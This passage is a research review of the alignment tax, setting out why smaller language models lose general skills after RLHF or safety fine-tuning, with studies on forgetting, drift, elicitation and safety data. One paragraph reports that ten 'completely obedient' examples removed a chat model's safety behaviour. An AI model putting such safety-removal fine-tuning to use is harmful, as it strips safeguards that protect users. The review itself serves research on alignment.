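*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on mathematics, starting from checkpoints of a 1B model. Supervised training lowered scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Fragility may therefore matter less under reinforcement learning, but the model was pretrained on at most 50 tokens per parameter, too few to test heavy overtraining. The reward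 was also for correct answers rather than human preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Fragile weights could still have contributed to the losses in Bai and colleagues' smallest model, which probably had far more tokens per parameter than any of Springer and colleagues' controlled runs. But fragility from overtraining, like saturation, is unlikely to cause the tax in models just below 10B parameters. It also cannot explain the bonus in larger models, because sturdier weights would only limit the damage from training.

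## Whether larger models forget less, and whether size is the cause

Bai and colleagues expected large models to do well partly because earlier work had found that larger models forget less. Most later experiments support this finding when the measure of forgetting accounts for each model's starting performance. But forgetting also depends on how far training moves a model's predictions, on the learning rate, and on whether any old data stays in the training mixture. These factors often change with size, and some affect forgetting as much as a large increase in size does.

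### Image classifiers and the pretraining they need

Much of the early evidence came from *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2022), in which Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer worked mainly with image classifiers. They pretrained vision transformers with 5.7M to 86.7M parameters, and ResNets, an older kind of network, with 14M to 62.6M, on about 14 million labelled images. Each model then learned to classify five kinds of object, such as cats and cars, and then five others, such as dogs and ships. While learning the second set, the smallest transformer lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first set, and the largest lost less than 0.5%.

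Size alone did not give this protection, since ResNets without pretraining forgot roughly the same amount at every size. Pretrained ResNets forgot less, even when the researchers cut short their training on the first set so that both kinds started with equal accuracy. This counts against the capacity hypothesis, because a network that has learned nothing else should have the most spare capacity. Longer pretraining also reduced forgetting in every model they tested, which is the opposite of what the saturation and fragile-weight explanations predict. However, these networks may not have trained for long enough to use up their capacity.

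Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models forget less because they represent different classes in more nearly perpendicular directions. To measure this, they took the activation vectors for images of two classes, $A$ and $B$, and computed

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Theta_{AB}\Theta_{AB}^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(\Theta_{AA}\Theta_{AA}^\top)\,\operatorname{Tr}(\Theta_{BB}\Theta_{BB}^\top)}}$$

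where $\Theta_{AB}$ is the table of inner products between the vectors of one class and those of the other. The overlap is 0 if every vector in $A$ is perpendicular to every vector in $B$, and 1 if the two classes produce the same vectors. Between classes from different tasks, it averaged 0.907 in a 42.5M ResNet without pretraining and 0.466 in the same network with it. In pretrained models the overlap fell as size grew, while in the others it had no clear trend. That matches the pattern of forgetting and fits the idea that crowding causes interference. But pretraining halved the overlap without making the network any wider, so width is not the only way to reduce crowding.

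These results concern skills learned in fine-tuning, but the alignment tax is a loss of skills from pretraining, and the same models did much worse on those. The table shows their accuracy on the pretraining images before and after they learned to recognize either the ten kinds of object or the digits in photographs of house numbers.

| Model | Before | After objects | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
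| ResNet, 14M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| ResNet, 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Transformer, 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Transformer, 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Transformer, 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |

The largest transformer clearly kept the most. The ResNets lost almost everything after training on house numbers, whatever their size. The larger ResNet lost more points than the smaller one, 44 against 38, but only because it started with a higher score.

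Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models of 57M to 8.6B parameters, which they fine-tuned on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined performance on both tasks improved with size. But larger language models are already better at both tasks before fine-tuning, so this is weak evidence that they forget less. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes the evidence from practical networks as mixed. It notes that longer training can remove the benefit of size, and finds that the effect of size depends on how much a network changes its internal features as it learns.

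### When larger models seem to forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported the opposite trend. They took BLOOMZ models of 1.1B to 7.1B parameters, which had already gone through instruction tuning, and trained them on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline. After each task they tested the models on general benchmarks. Their measure of forgetting on a benchmark was

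$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0 - R_m}{R_0}$$

where $R_0$ is the original score, $R_m$ is the score after $m$ tasks and $N$ is the number of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, forgetting rose steadily from 9.5% in the smallest model to 18.4% in the largest.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The 1.1B model fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, and the 7.1B model fell from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended near chance, and the larger model could lose more points before getting there because it started higher. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the trend.

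Their reading comprehension test is more informative, because every model finished above chance. Its questions also have four options, so guessing would score about 25 points. The last column of the table subtracts those 25 points from each score before working out the share lost.

| Model | Before | After all five tasks | Share of score lost | Share of score above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
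| 1.1B | 36.8% | 27.3% | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7B | 42.7% | 30.1% | 29% | 71% |
| 3B | 48.3% | 31.4% | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.8% | 33.1% | 32% | 66% |

The larger models mostly forgot more by the first measure but less by the second. The second measure is better here because a model cannot lose the points it would earn by guessing through forgetting. The larger models also still scored higher at the end.

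This problem does not undermine the original finding about alignment. A small model that scores close to chance has few points to lose, so this floor effect would hide a tax in small models rather than create one.

### Drift as an explanation

According to the drift account, a small model forgets more because training moves it further. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give good evidence for the first half of this account, that drift predicts forgetting. They trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised training, and tried dozens of settings for each. They tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially.

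With both methods, forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image network. Measures of how far the image network's weights or activations had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

The image network's task shows why two equally accurate models can drift by different amounts. The network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose the image shows an even digit, and the network starts by giving all ten digits a probability of 0.1. Training could make the network always right on this image by spreading the probability equally over the five even digits. Each then gets 0.2, and the drift is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Training could also make it always right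 by having it always answer "0" for this image, in which case the drift is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ nats.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to its starting point because it reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. Supervised training pulls the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains, even if the model was unlikely to give them. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by choosing labels for the image network that kept drift as low as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage came from the small drift rather than the training method itself.

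Their proof also suggests how size could matter. If a model starts with a probability $p$ of answering correctly, the nearest model that always answers correctly has a drift of

$$D_{\min} = -\log p$$

To become right every time, a model that is right half the time must drift by at least 0.69 nats, and one that is right 5% of the time by at least 3.00 nats. If a larger model already does what its developers want more of the time, it can learn to do so reliably with less drift. Size would then reduce forgetting even if spare capacity played no part.

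Shenfeld and colleagues found no such benefit from size when they repeated the supervised training on science questions with Qwen models of 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. The larger models started with better general skills, but the trade-off was the same at every size, and high accuracy on the new task came with a substantial loss on the old ones. (They cite Luo and colleagues as evidence that larger models forget less, but Luo and colleagues reported the reverse.) The three sizes lie on both sides of the 10B boundary at which Bai and colleagues saw the tax become a bonus. However, Shenfeld and colleagues tested size on only one task, and supervised labels can move a model of any size far from its starting point. The result might be different under reinforcement learning.

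Drift also does not fully replace capacity as an explanation for forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why drift on a new task damages old skills, and they list interference and limited capacity among the possible reasons. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, models of every size drifted about the same amount for a given gain in reward. If equal drift did more damage in the small models, something about their size would still have to explain the difference.

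### The same new text for every size

*A Deafening Silence* covers a wider range of model sizes. It trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much their loss rose on English and code.

| Model | Korean tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Forgetting (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.25 | 0.00003 | 1.45 |
| 410M | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
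| 1.4B | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.47 |
| 6.9B | 0.006 | 0.00003 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.10 |

Training at a learning rate of 0.0003 destabilized the 160M model, and its forgetting reached 3.1 nats. The 12B model forgot one-thirtieth as much, but the 160M model forgets only about half as much when it trains at the lower learning rate in the table.

The learning rate probably also explains part of the remaining trend. Forgetting fell about fourfold between 1.4B and 6.9B, where the rate also dropped from 0.0001 to 0.00003. In one of the Korean experiments, the higher of these two rates caused roughly four times as much forgetting as the lower one, and 0.6% more learning. The rate cannot explain the whole trend, since the 160M model forgot 13 times as much as the 6.9B model at the same rate of 0.00003.

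The other difference is that a fixed amount of text is much smaller relative to a large model's size. *A Deafening Silence* argues that forgetting is only delayed in large models, and supports this with runs of 160 million tokens. Between 40 million and 160 million tokens, forgetting rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in the 6.9B model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12B model. (These runs used different learning-rate schedules from those in the table, so their values at 40 million tokens differ.) Short runs therefore understate forgetting in large models. But nearly all of the increase came in the first half of the extra training, after which forgetting levelled off far below the 160M-parameter model's. These results don't suggest that a 12B model would eventually forget as much as the 160M one.

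The same experiments reduced forgetting by adjusting Adam, the optimizer that magnifies the small updates to the output embeddings of tokens missing from the Korean text. Leaving aside a small separate term, Adam changes a weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat v$ is a running average of its square. The constant $\epsilon$ is normally $10^{-8}$ and prevents division by zero. Suppose an unused token has a steady gradient of $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The step is then 83% of the learning rate, even though the gradient is tiny, because Adam divides the gradient by its own size. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, the step shrinks to 0.05% of the learning rate. Weights with much larger gradients keep more of their step.

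Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ in only the output layer, which adds no parameters, removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410M to 12B parameters, usually with no loss of learning. But when the models trained on English instructions, whose vocabulary they already used, it removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. So this mechanism is unlikely to explain much of the tax from alignment training in English.

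### Size in the forgetting law

The forgetting law of Bethune and colleagues separates the effect of model size, $N$, from the effect of the amount of new text, $D_{\text{ft}}$. Without replay, it reduces to $\Delta L = A\,D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}/N^{\alpha} + E$. Across the 12 kinds of text, $\alpha$ ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so doubling a model's size cuts the first term by 20% to 43%.

In all 12 cases $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so a larger model keeps an advantage even when its new data grows in proportion to its size. The two would be equal if forgetting depended only on the amount of new text per parameter. For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30, so making both the model and the new dataset ten times larger cuts the first term by 64%. These results are better evidence for a real benefit of size than the Korean experiments.

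The learning rate also complicates this result. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at one-thirtieth of its highest pretraining rate, which was about three times lower for the two largest models than for the other three. The resulting smaller updates could account for some of the benefit of size. But when they fitted the law to only the three smaller models, which all used the same rate, it still predicted the larger models' pretraining loss after fine-tuning with an average error of 0.83%. This test is rather coarse because forgetting is a small part of that loss.

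The law uses a model's total parameter count, but the number of parameters that fine-tuning can change has the opposite effect. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that with LoRA, forgetting grew with both the number of trainable parameters and the number of training steps. Larger adapters had more room for new material but caused more forgetting, probably because they could change the model's behaviour more.

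### Reducing the tax without adding parameters

From the start, developers reduced the alignment tax without changing model size. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022, it mixed updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This form of replay reduced the performance drops on public benchmarks.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tried a different remedy on a 3B model, OpenLLaMA-3B, after training it on Bai and colleagues' data. It averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

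$$\theta = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + w\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

A weight $w$ of 1 keeps the trained model, and lower values move it back towards the original. Mixing the two models this way gave the best trade-off between reward and retained skills of the methods the researchers compared. It probably works partly by undoing some of the drift from the original, so it also loses some of what the model learned from RLHF.

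The alignment tax also depends on the training data. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), an 8B Llama model trained on the full set of helpfulness comparisons from Bai and colleagues lost an average of 5.35 points across five general benchmarks. Training on a random selection of the data reduced that loss by 61%, to 2.09 points, but reduced the gain in alignment score by only 16%, from 3.76 to 3.16. The loss did not shrink on every benchmark. The programming score dropped from 66.5 to 62.8 with the full set and to 59.2 with the random selection.

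Luo and colleagues trained a 7B LLaMA model on five writing tasks, and its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 26.8%. When they added 10,000 general instructions to the training data, the score fell only to 30%. General instruction tuning beforehand also helped. By their measure, forgetting on MMLU as a whole was 34.6% in the original LLaMA and 18.1% in Alpaca, a version of the same model already trained on 52,000 instructions.

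If a small model can learn the new behaviour equally well and keep its old skills, its size was not the limiting factor. Weight averaging and training on less data do not quite meet this test, because each loses part of the new behaviour. Bethune and colleagues' 1% replay comes closer, because it barely changed the best loss the models reached on the new text. In one small-model run, the replay was only about 600,000 tokens. Sun and colleagues' 0.5B model, trained with gradient projection, also comes close.

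Size can still matter in a model that has room for both, because a large model seems to tolerate careless fine-tuning better.

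## Large models may already have the behaviour

A large model may tolerate careless fine-tuning because it has less to learn. Pretraining text contains many polite answers, careful explanations and refusals, and a large model can learn to imitate them before it receives any feedback. Post-training then only has to make that behaviour the default. A small model that never learned the behaviour has to acquire it during post-training, which risks damaging its other skills. On this elicitation account, the tax falls with size because larger models need less change.

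### A tax without training

Askell and colleagues gave seven models, from 13M to 52B parameters, a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The assistant never refused a harmful request in these conversations. The prompt still improved the models' choices in tests of harmlessness and made their writing less toxic. When the models had to continue toxic text, the prompt reduced toxicity more in larger models. Larger models seem to have inferred a general character from the examples, which would be difficult unless pretraining had taught them about such characters.

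The researchers also measured how the prompt affected the models' performance. On two tests of writing Python functions, it lowered the scores of smaller models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models, the two sizes that later gained from RLHF in zero-shot tests. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear effect of model size.

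A prompt overwrites nothing in the model, so a tax in small models and a bonus in large ones can arise without displacement. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the small models. It was about 4,600 words long and filled more than half of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once, and small models may handle that much text poorly. Crowded representations could also contribute, since a long prompt activates many features at once.

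The bonus on the coding tests may come from how the problems were phrased. When the researchers used the prompt, they also rephrased each problem as a conversation in which the assistant claims to have tested the function and found it correct. Code that follows such a claim is probably better than average, so a model that uses the claim should write better code. On Lambada, changes in formatting affected scores far more than the prompt did.

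### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed a strong version of the elicitation account called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a 65B LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. People tended to prefer its answers to those of a 65B model trained on 52,000 examples, and rated them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 training examples involved harmful requests, but the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test questions safely. It did worse on the ten with malicious intent, answering six safely.

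Zhou and colleagues also trained a 7B model, and its ratings did not improve when they used up to 16 times as much data. This smaller model could also learn from 1,000 examples, though training was more stable with at least 2,000.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how alignment changes a model's output. They took answers written by an aligned 7B model and checked how its pretrained version ranked the chosen token at each position. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chosen token was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. The remaining differences were mostly in words that convey style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry".

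This measure makes alignment look somewhat more superficial than it is. At each position, the pretrained model is given everything the aligned model has written so far, so it only has to continue an answer that has already begun well. Most disagreements between the two models came near the start. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since a single "sorry" can turn an answer into a refusal.

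Lin and colleagues then tried to align pretrained models using only a prompt with general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, safety and four other qualities. The table shows the average scores.

| Pretrained model | Prompt only | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2, 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |
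| Mistral, 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |

Prompting did worse than tuning in the small Llama model and better in the large one, as the elicitation account predicts. But it also did better in Mistral, which is no larger than the small Llama model, so the quality of pretraining seems to matter as well as size. When the prompt had eight examples instead of three, the small Llama model's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97 and its other five scores all fell, so the added examples caused a small alignment tax.

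### Critics of the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that such ratings reward style. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8B Llama-3 model on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time.

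They also varied the amount of training data. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Performance followed a power law in the number of examples, and larger models gained more from additional data. If large models only had to select a behaviour they already had, they should have stopped improving sooner than small ones. Their continued gains fit the idea that they learn more from each example.

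According to Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, part of this dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge". They replace these with a number of bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

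This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

One program of just 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained 32B OLMo 3 model's score on school mathematics from below 30% to 72.2%. Reaching a model's best score took longer programs. The 7B OLMo 3 model needed about 5 million bits, a tiny fraction of the 14 billion bits it could store at 2 bits per parameter. SmolLM3, a 3B model, stopped improving only at 50 billion bits, about the size of a full copy of its weights. These two models come from different developers and reached different scores, so comparing them gives weak evidence about the effect of model size. These program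 lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs might achieve the same scores.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same framework to answer *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counts knowledge as superficial only if adapting a model's output layer can bring it out. Reasoning tasks fail that test, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model may store what it needs in a form that the output layer cannot reach on its own.

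### How many dimensions fine-tuning needs

Another way to measure how much a model must change is to restrict the directions in which training can move its weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only $d$ numbers, $v$, and used a fixed random map $P$ to spread them over all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(v)$$

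Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model. The intrinsic dimension of a task, $d_{90}$, is the smallest $d$ that achieves 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the restricted model must reach 76.5%.

The table shows their estimates for two tasks, recognizing paraphrases and recognizing duplicate questions. The large version of each model has roughly three times as many parameters as the base version.

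| Model | Paraphrases | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT, large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa, base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa, large | 207 | 774 |

The same trend appeared across a wider range of models, although their pretraining differed. Spare parameters alone would not necessarily produce it. If a task imposes $k$ independent linear conditions on the weights, a random subspace generally needs $k$ dimensions to satisfy them all, however many parameters the network has. In this simplified case, extra parameters do not lower the intrinsic dimension, so the decline would have to come from something else, such as what the larger models had learned.

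Longer pretraining had a similar effect. When Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained the base RoBERTa model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell steadily as pretraining continued. These results suggest that a longer-trained model needs less room to learn something new, although on the saturation account it also has less room available.

However, a low intrinsic dimension does not mean that the model keeps its old skills. The random map spreads each of the 207 numbers across the whole network, and the researchers measured only performance on the new task.

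Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues found a similar trend when they used reinforcement learning to train very small updates. Their method starts by finding the strongest directions in each weight matrix $W$, which they store in the matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. The new matrix is

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

where the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. The update can therefore do no more than recombine directions that the matrix already uses strongly, which suits elicitation.

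They trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. The table shows the small updates' average gain as a share of the average gain from full fine-tuning.

| Trained parameters (3B / 7B model) | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / 13 | 29% | 66% |
| 252 / 196 | 80% | 87% |
| 129,024 / 100,352 | 93% | 96% |

The larger model benefited much more from the smallest updates. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that it already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. Pretraining also mattered, since Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. The experiments covered only mathematics. Before these updates, the 7B model scored 88.2% on school mathematics in this comparison, rather than the 76% in the earlier experiment, so training 13 parameters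 added only 3.6 points on that benchmark.

### Sparse updates

Reinforcement learning often leaves most weights unchanged even when it is free to alter all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised training. In one model family trained on preferences, 81.4% of weights stayed the same at 8B parameters and 95.2% at 70B.

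The percentages imply that more weights changed in the 70B model (about 3.4 billion) than in the 8B model (about 1.5 billion), so the lower percentage for the 70B model is misleading as evidence that large models change less. The updates were also nearly full-rank, which means that they were not confined to a few directions in each matrix.

Much of the sparsity may come from rounding. Developers usually store these weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that this format cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates, so many of its changes are too small to register, and raising the rate makes more weights change. If the developers trained the 70B model at a lower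 rate, the lower rate alone could explain its sparser update.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) partly disagrees. It finds that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the strongest directions in the pretrained weights, and argues that rounding makes this tendency more visible but does not cause it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that updates become less sparse as reinforcement learning continues.

### Skills that training hides

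Training can also do the reverse of elicitation and hide a skill that the model still has. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed this with invented biographies. They taught a model about 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

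To test whether the model had lost the facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to about 96%, even when they did this at the end of training on the new people. The retraining could not have taught the model the test answers, so the model must have kept nearly all the facts. Freezing the model's lowest layers during the new training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. Freezing reduces the number of trainable parameters, so the improvement did not come from giving the new task more capacity.

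Zheng and colleagues saw an even faster change in safety behaviour. Ten examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to be completely obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%. The recovery is weaker evidence that the original behaviour survived, because the score measures only how often a model resists harmful requests. A model that had newly learned to refuse everything would also score well.

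Sometimes a different prompt is enough to restore a lost capability, as Palit and colleagues note, citing work by Kotha and colleagues. Their own theory explains when fine-tuning will hide old facts. In a simplified memory network, the internal representation $h$ of an old fact changes during training at a rate of approximately

$$\dot h = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much structure the old and new facts share, and $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their representations. If all the new answers are of one kind, the individual gradients point the same way and add up. The result is the shared shift that hid the old facts in their transformer experiment. If the new answers are varied, the gradients mostly cancel, and forgetting is slow and steady instead.

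Alignment data often have a uniform style, so they may well cause a shared shift of this kind. In a possible example from Lin and colleagues, the pretrained Mistral model, given their prompt, correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the tuned version denied it. They also cite a 13B LLaMA model whose score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 36.9 to 2.8 after instruction tuning. This drop could reflect a new way of answering more than lost ability, but nobody reports trying to restore the skill.

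If post-training mostly hides skills in small models, much of their alignment tax has little to do with storage. The effect of size would still be unexplained, because these experiments do not show that post-training hides skills more easily in small models than in large ones.

### When post-training teaches something new

A better score after training does not show whether the model gained a skill or started using one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about both supervised training and reinforcement learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes telling the two apart by measuring how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from its training data, since teaching a skill should take more bits than eliciting it.

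Reinforcement learning has particular difficulty teaching new skills because it can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes gives. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, improving much on the pretrained model can, in the worst case, take an exponential number of reward queries.

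Reinforcement learning may also teach new skills. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a study called ProRL, which argues that a model given long reinforcement learning can solve problems that the pretrained model fails even after many attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which a model had the component skills of a task but had never seen them combined, and reinforcement learning taught it combinations that carried over to new tasks. It concludes that the effect of post-training depends on what the pretrained model can already do. The same training could therefore elicit a behaviour that a large model already has and teach that behaviour to a small model that lacks it.

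### How elicitation depends on capacity

Capacity can still matter under the elicitation account. If Huang and colleagues are right that small networks fail to keep rare skills in pretraining, a large model may already have the wanted behaviour before post-training because it had more capacity during pretraining. Size would then matter mainly during pretraining, and spare capacity at the end of it may matter little.

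The Mistral and RoBERTa results suggest that, among models of the same size, what a model has already learned can also reduce how much it needs to change. Neither comparison measured whether needing less change helped the models keep their other skills.

Elicitation is also a more complete explanation for large models than for small ones. It accounts for a bonus in large models, because bringing out a general ability to follow instructions can improve many tasks at once. It explains why small models have more to learn, but not why that learning damages other skills. The damage is not inevitable, since Sun and colleagues avoided much of it in a 0.5B model with gradient projection.

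## Comparisons of small and large models after alignment training

The explanations so far all address a pattern from 2021 and 2022, in which small models showed an alignment tax and large ones showed a bonus. Later model families show this pattern only some of the time. Whether a small model loses more than a large one depends heavily on the training data and on the model it started from. Many comparisons across sizes also do not measure the tax.

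### Over 1,800 tasks in small models

Wei and colleagues suggested that about 40 tasks might fill the capacity of models with up to 8B parameters. Google researchers soon trained much smaller models on far more tasks. In 2022, Chung and colleagues introduced Flan 2022, a collection of over 1,800 tasks, and used it to train the Flan-T5 models. In *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes, from 80M to 11B parameters, on random selections of 8, 25, 50 and more tasks, up to the full set. They tested the models on MMLU, which is not in the collection.

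MMLU scores kept rising with the number of tasks at every size except the smallest, and the second-smallest model, with about 250M parameters, was still improving when it trained on the full set. If 40 tasks could fill an 8B model, a model one-thirtieth as large should have run out of capacity long before it reached the full set. The smallest model, with 80M parameters, may have reached a real limit. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold about 160 million bits, or about 11 bits for each of the collection's 15 million examples.

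By contrast, performance on eight tasks that were always part of the training peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined. Larger models peaked later and declined less. This looks like competition for capacity, although each of the eight tasks also made up a smaller share of the training as the number of tasks grew.

This experiment is stronger evidence against FLAN's explanation than against its result. The smallest selection had eight tasks, so the rising scores do not show whether tuned models did better than untuned ones. T5 is also a different kind of network, and the training data differed. Flan 2022 mixes prompts with and without worked examples, adds step-by-step reasoning and balances its sources. Longpre, Hou and colleagues tuned the same 3B model on each collection. On MMLU prompts with worked examples, it scored 34.8% after tuning on the original FLAN data and 52.4%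 after tuning on Flan 2022. Some of the trouble Wei and colleagues saw in small models could therefore have come from the data.

### The same safety data at several sizes

A more direct check is to give models of several sizes the same safety training and test their other skills before and after. When Sun and colleagues did this with Qwen models of up to 7B parameters, the loss in instruction-following ability did not consistently rise or fall with model size. No broader comparison from 2026 seems to have measured the alignment tax itself.

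The closest comparison, *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), is a year older. It fine-tuned five reasoning models on the same 1,000 safety examples with the same default settings, and tested safety on four benchmarks and reasoning on five. The last column gives the change on one of the reasoning benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Safety, before → after | Average reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
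|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen, 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | −3.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama, 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen, 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| Qwen, 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 |

Only the largest model gained on average, which resembles the older finding. But the average gives equal weight to all five benchmarks, and one of them, a mathematics competition, has 30 questions. Missing two more of those questions would lower the 1.5B model's average by about as much as its entire observed loss. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions and is much less noisy. On that benchmark, the smallest model lost the most and the largest gained the most, although chance alone could produce differences of around 0.6 points.

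Safety also rose by 54.5 points in the 1.5B model but by only 27.7 in the 32B model, so a higher tax at 1.5B could simply result from a larger change. *Safety Tax* found this pattern at a single size, 32B, where training on direct refusals restored more safety than training on the SafeChain dataset but also reduced reasoning accuracy more.

Wang and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on other safety data, including SafeChain and a version of their own dataset with lower quality scores. Their results show how much a size trend can depend on the data:

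| Safety data | Reasoning, 1.5B | Reasoning, 7B | Final safety, 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | −2.9 | +0.2 | 66.1 / 67.1 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | −4.2 | −0.7 | 71.3 / 70.6 |
| STAR-1, lower-scoring | −2.6 | −2.7 | 76.0 / 83.9 |
| STAR-1 | −1.2 | −3.0 | 90.3 / 93.3 |

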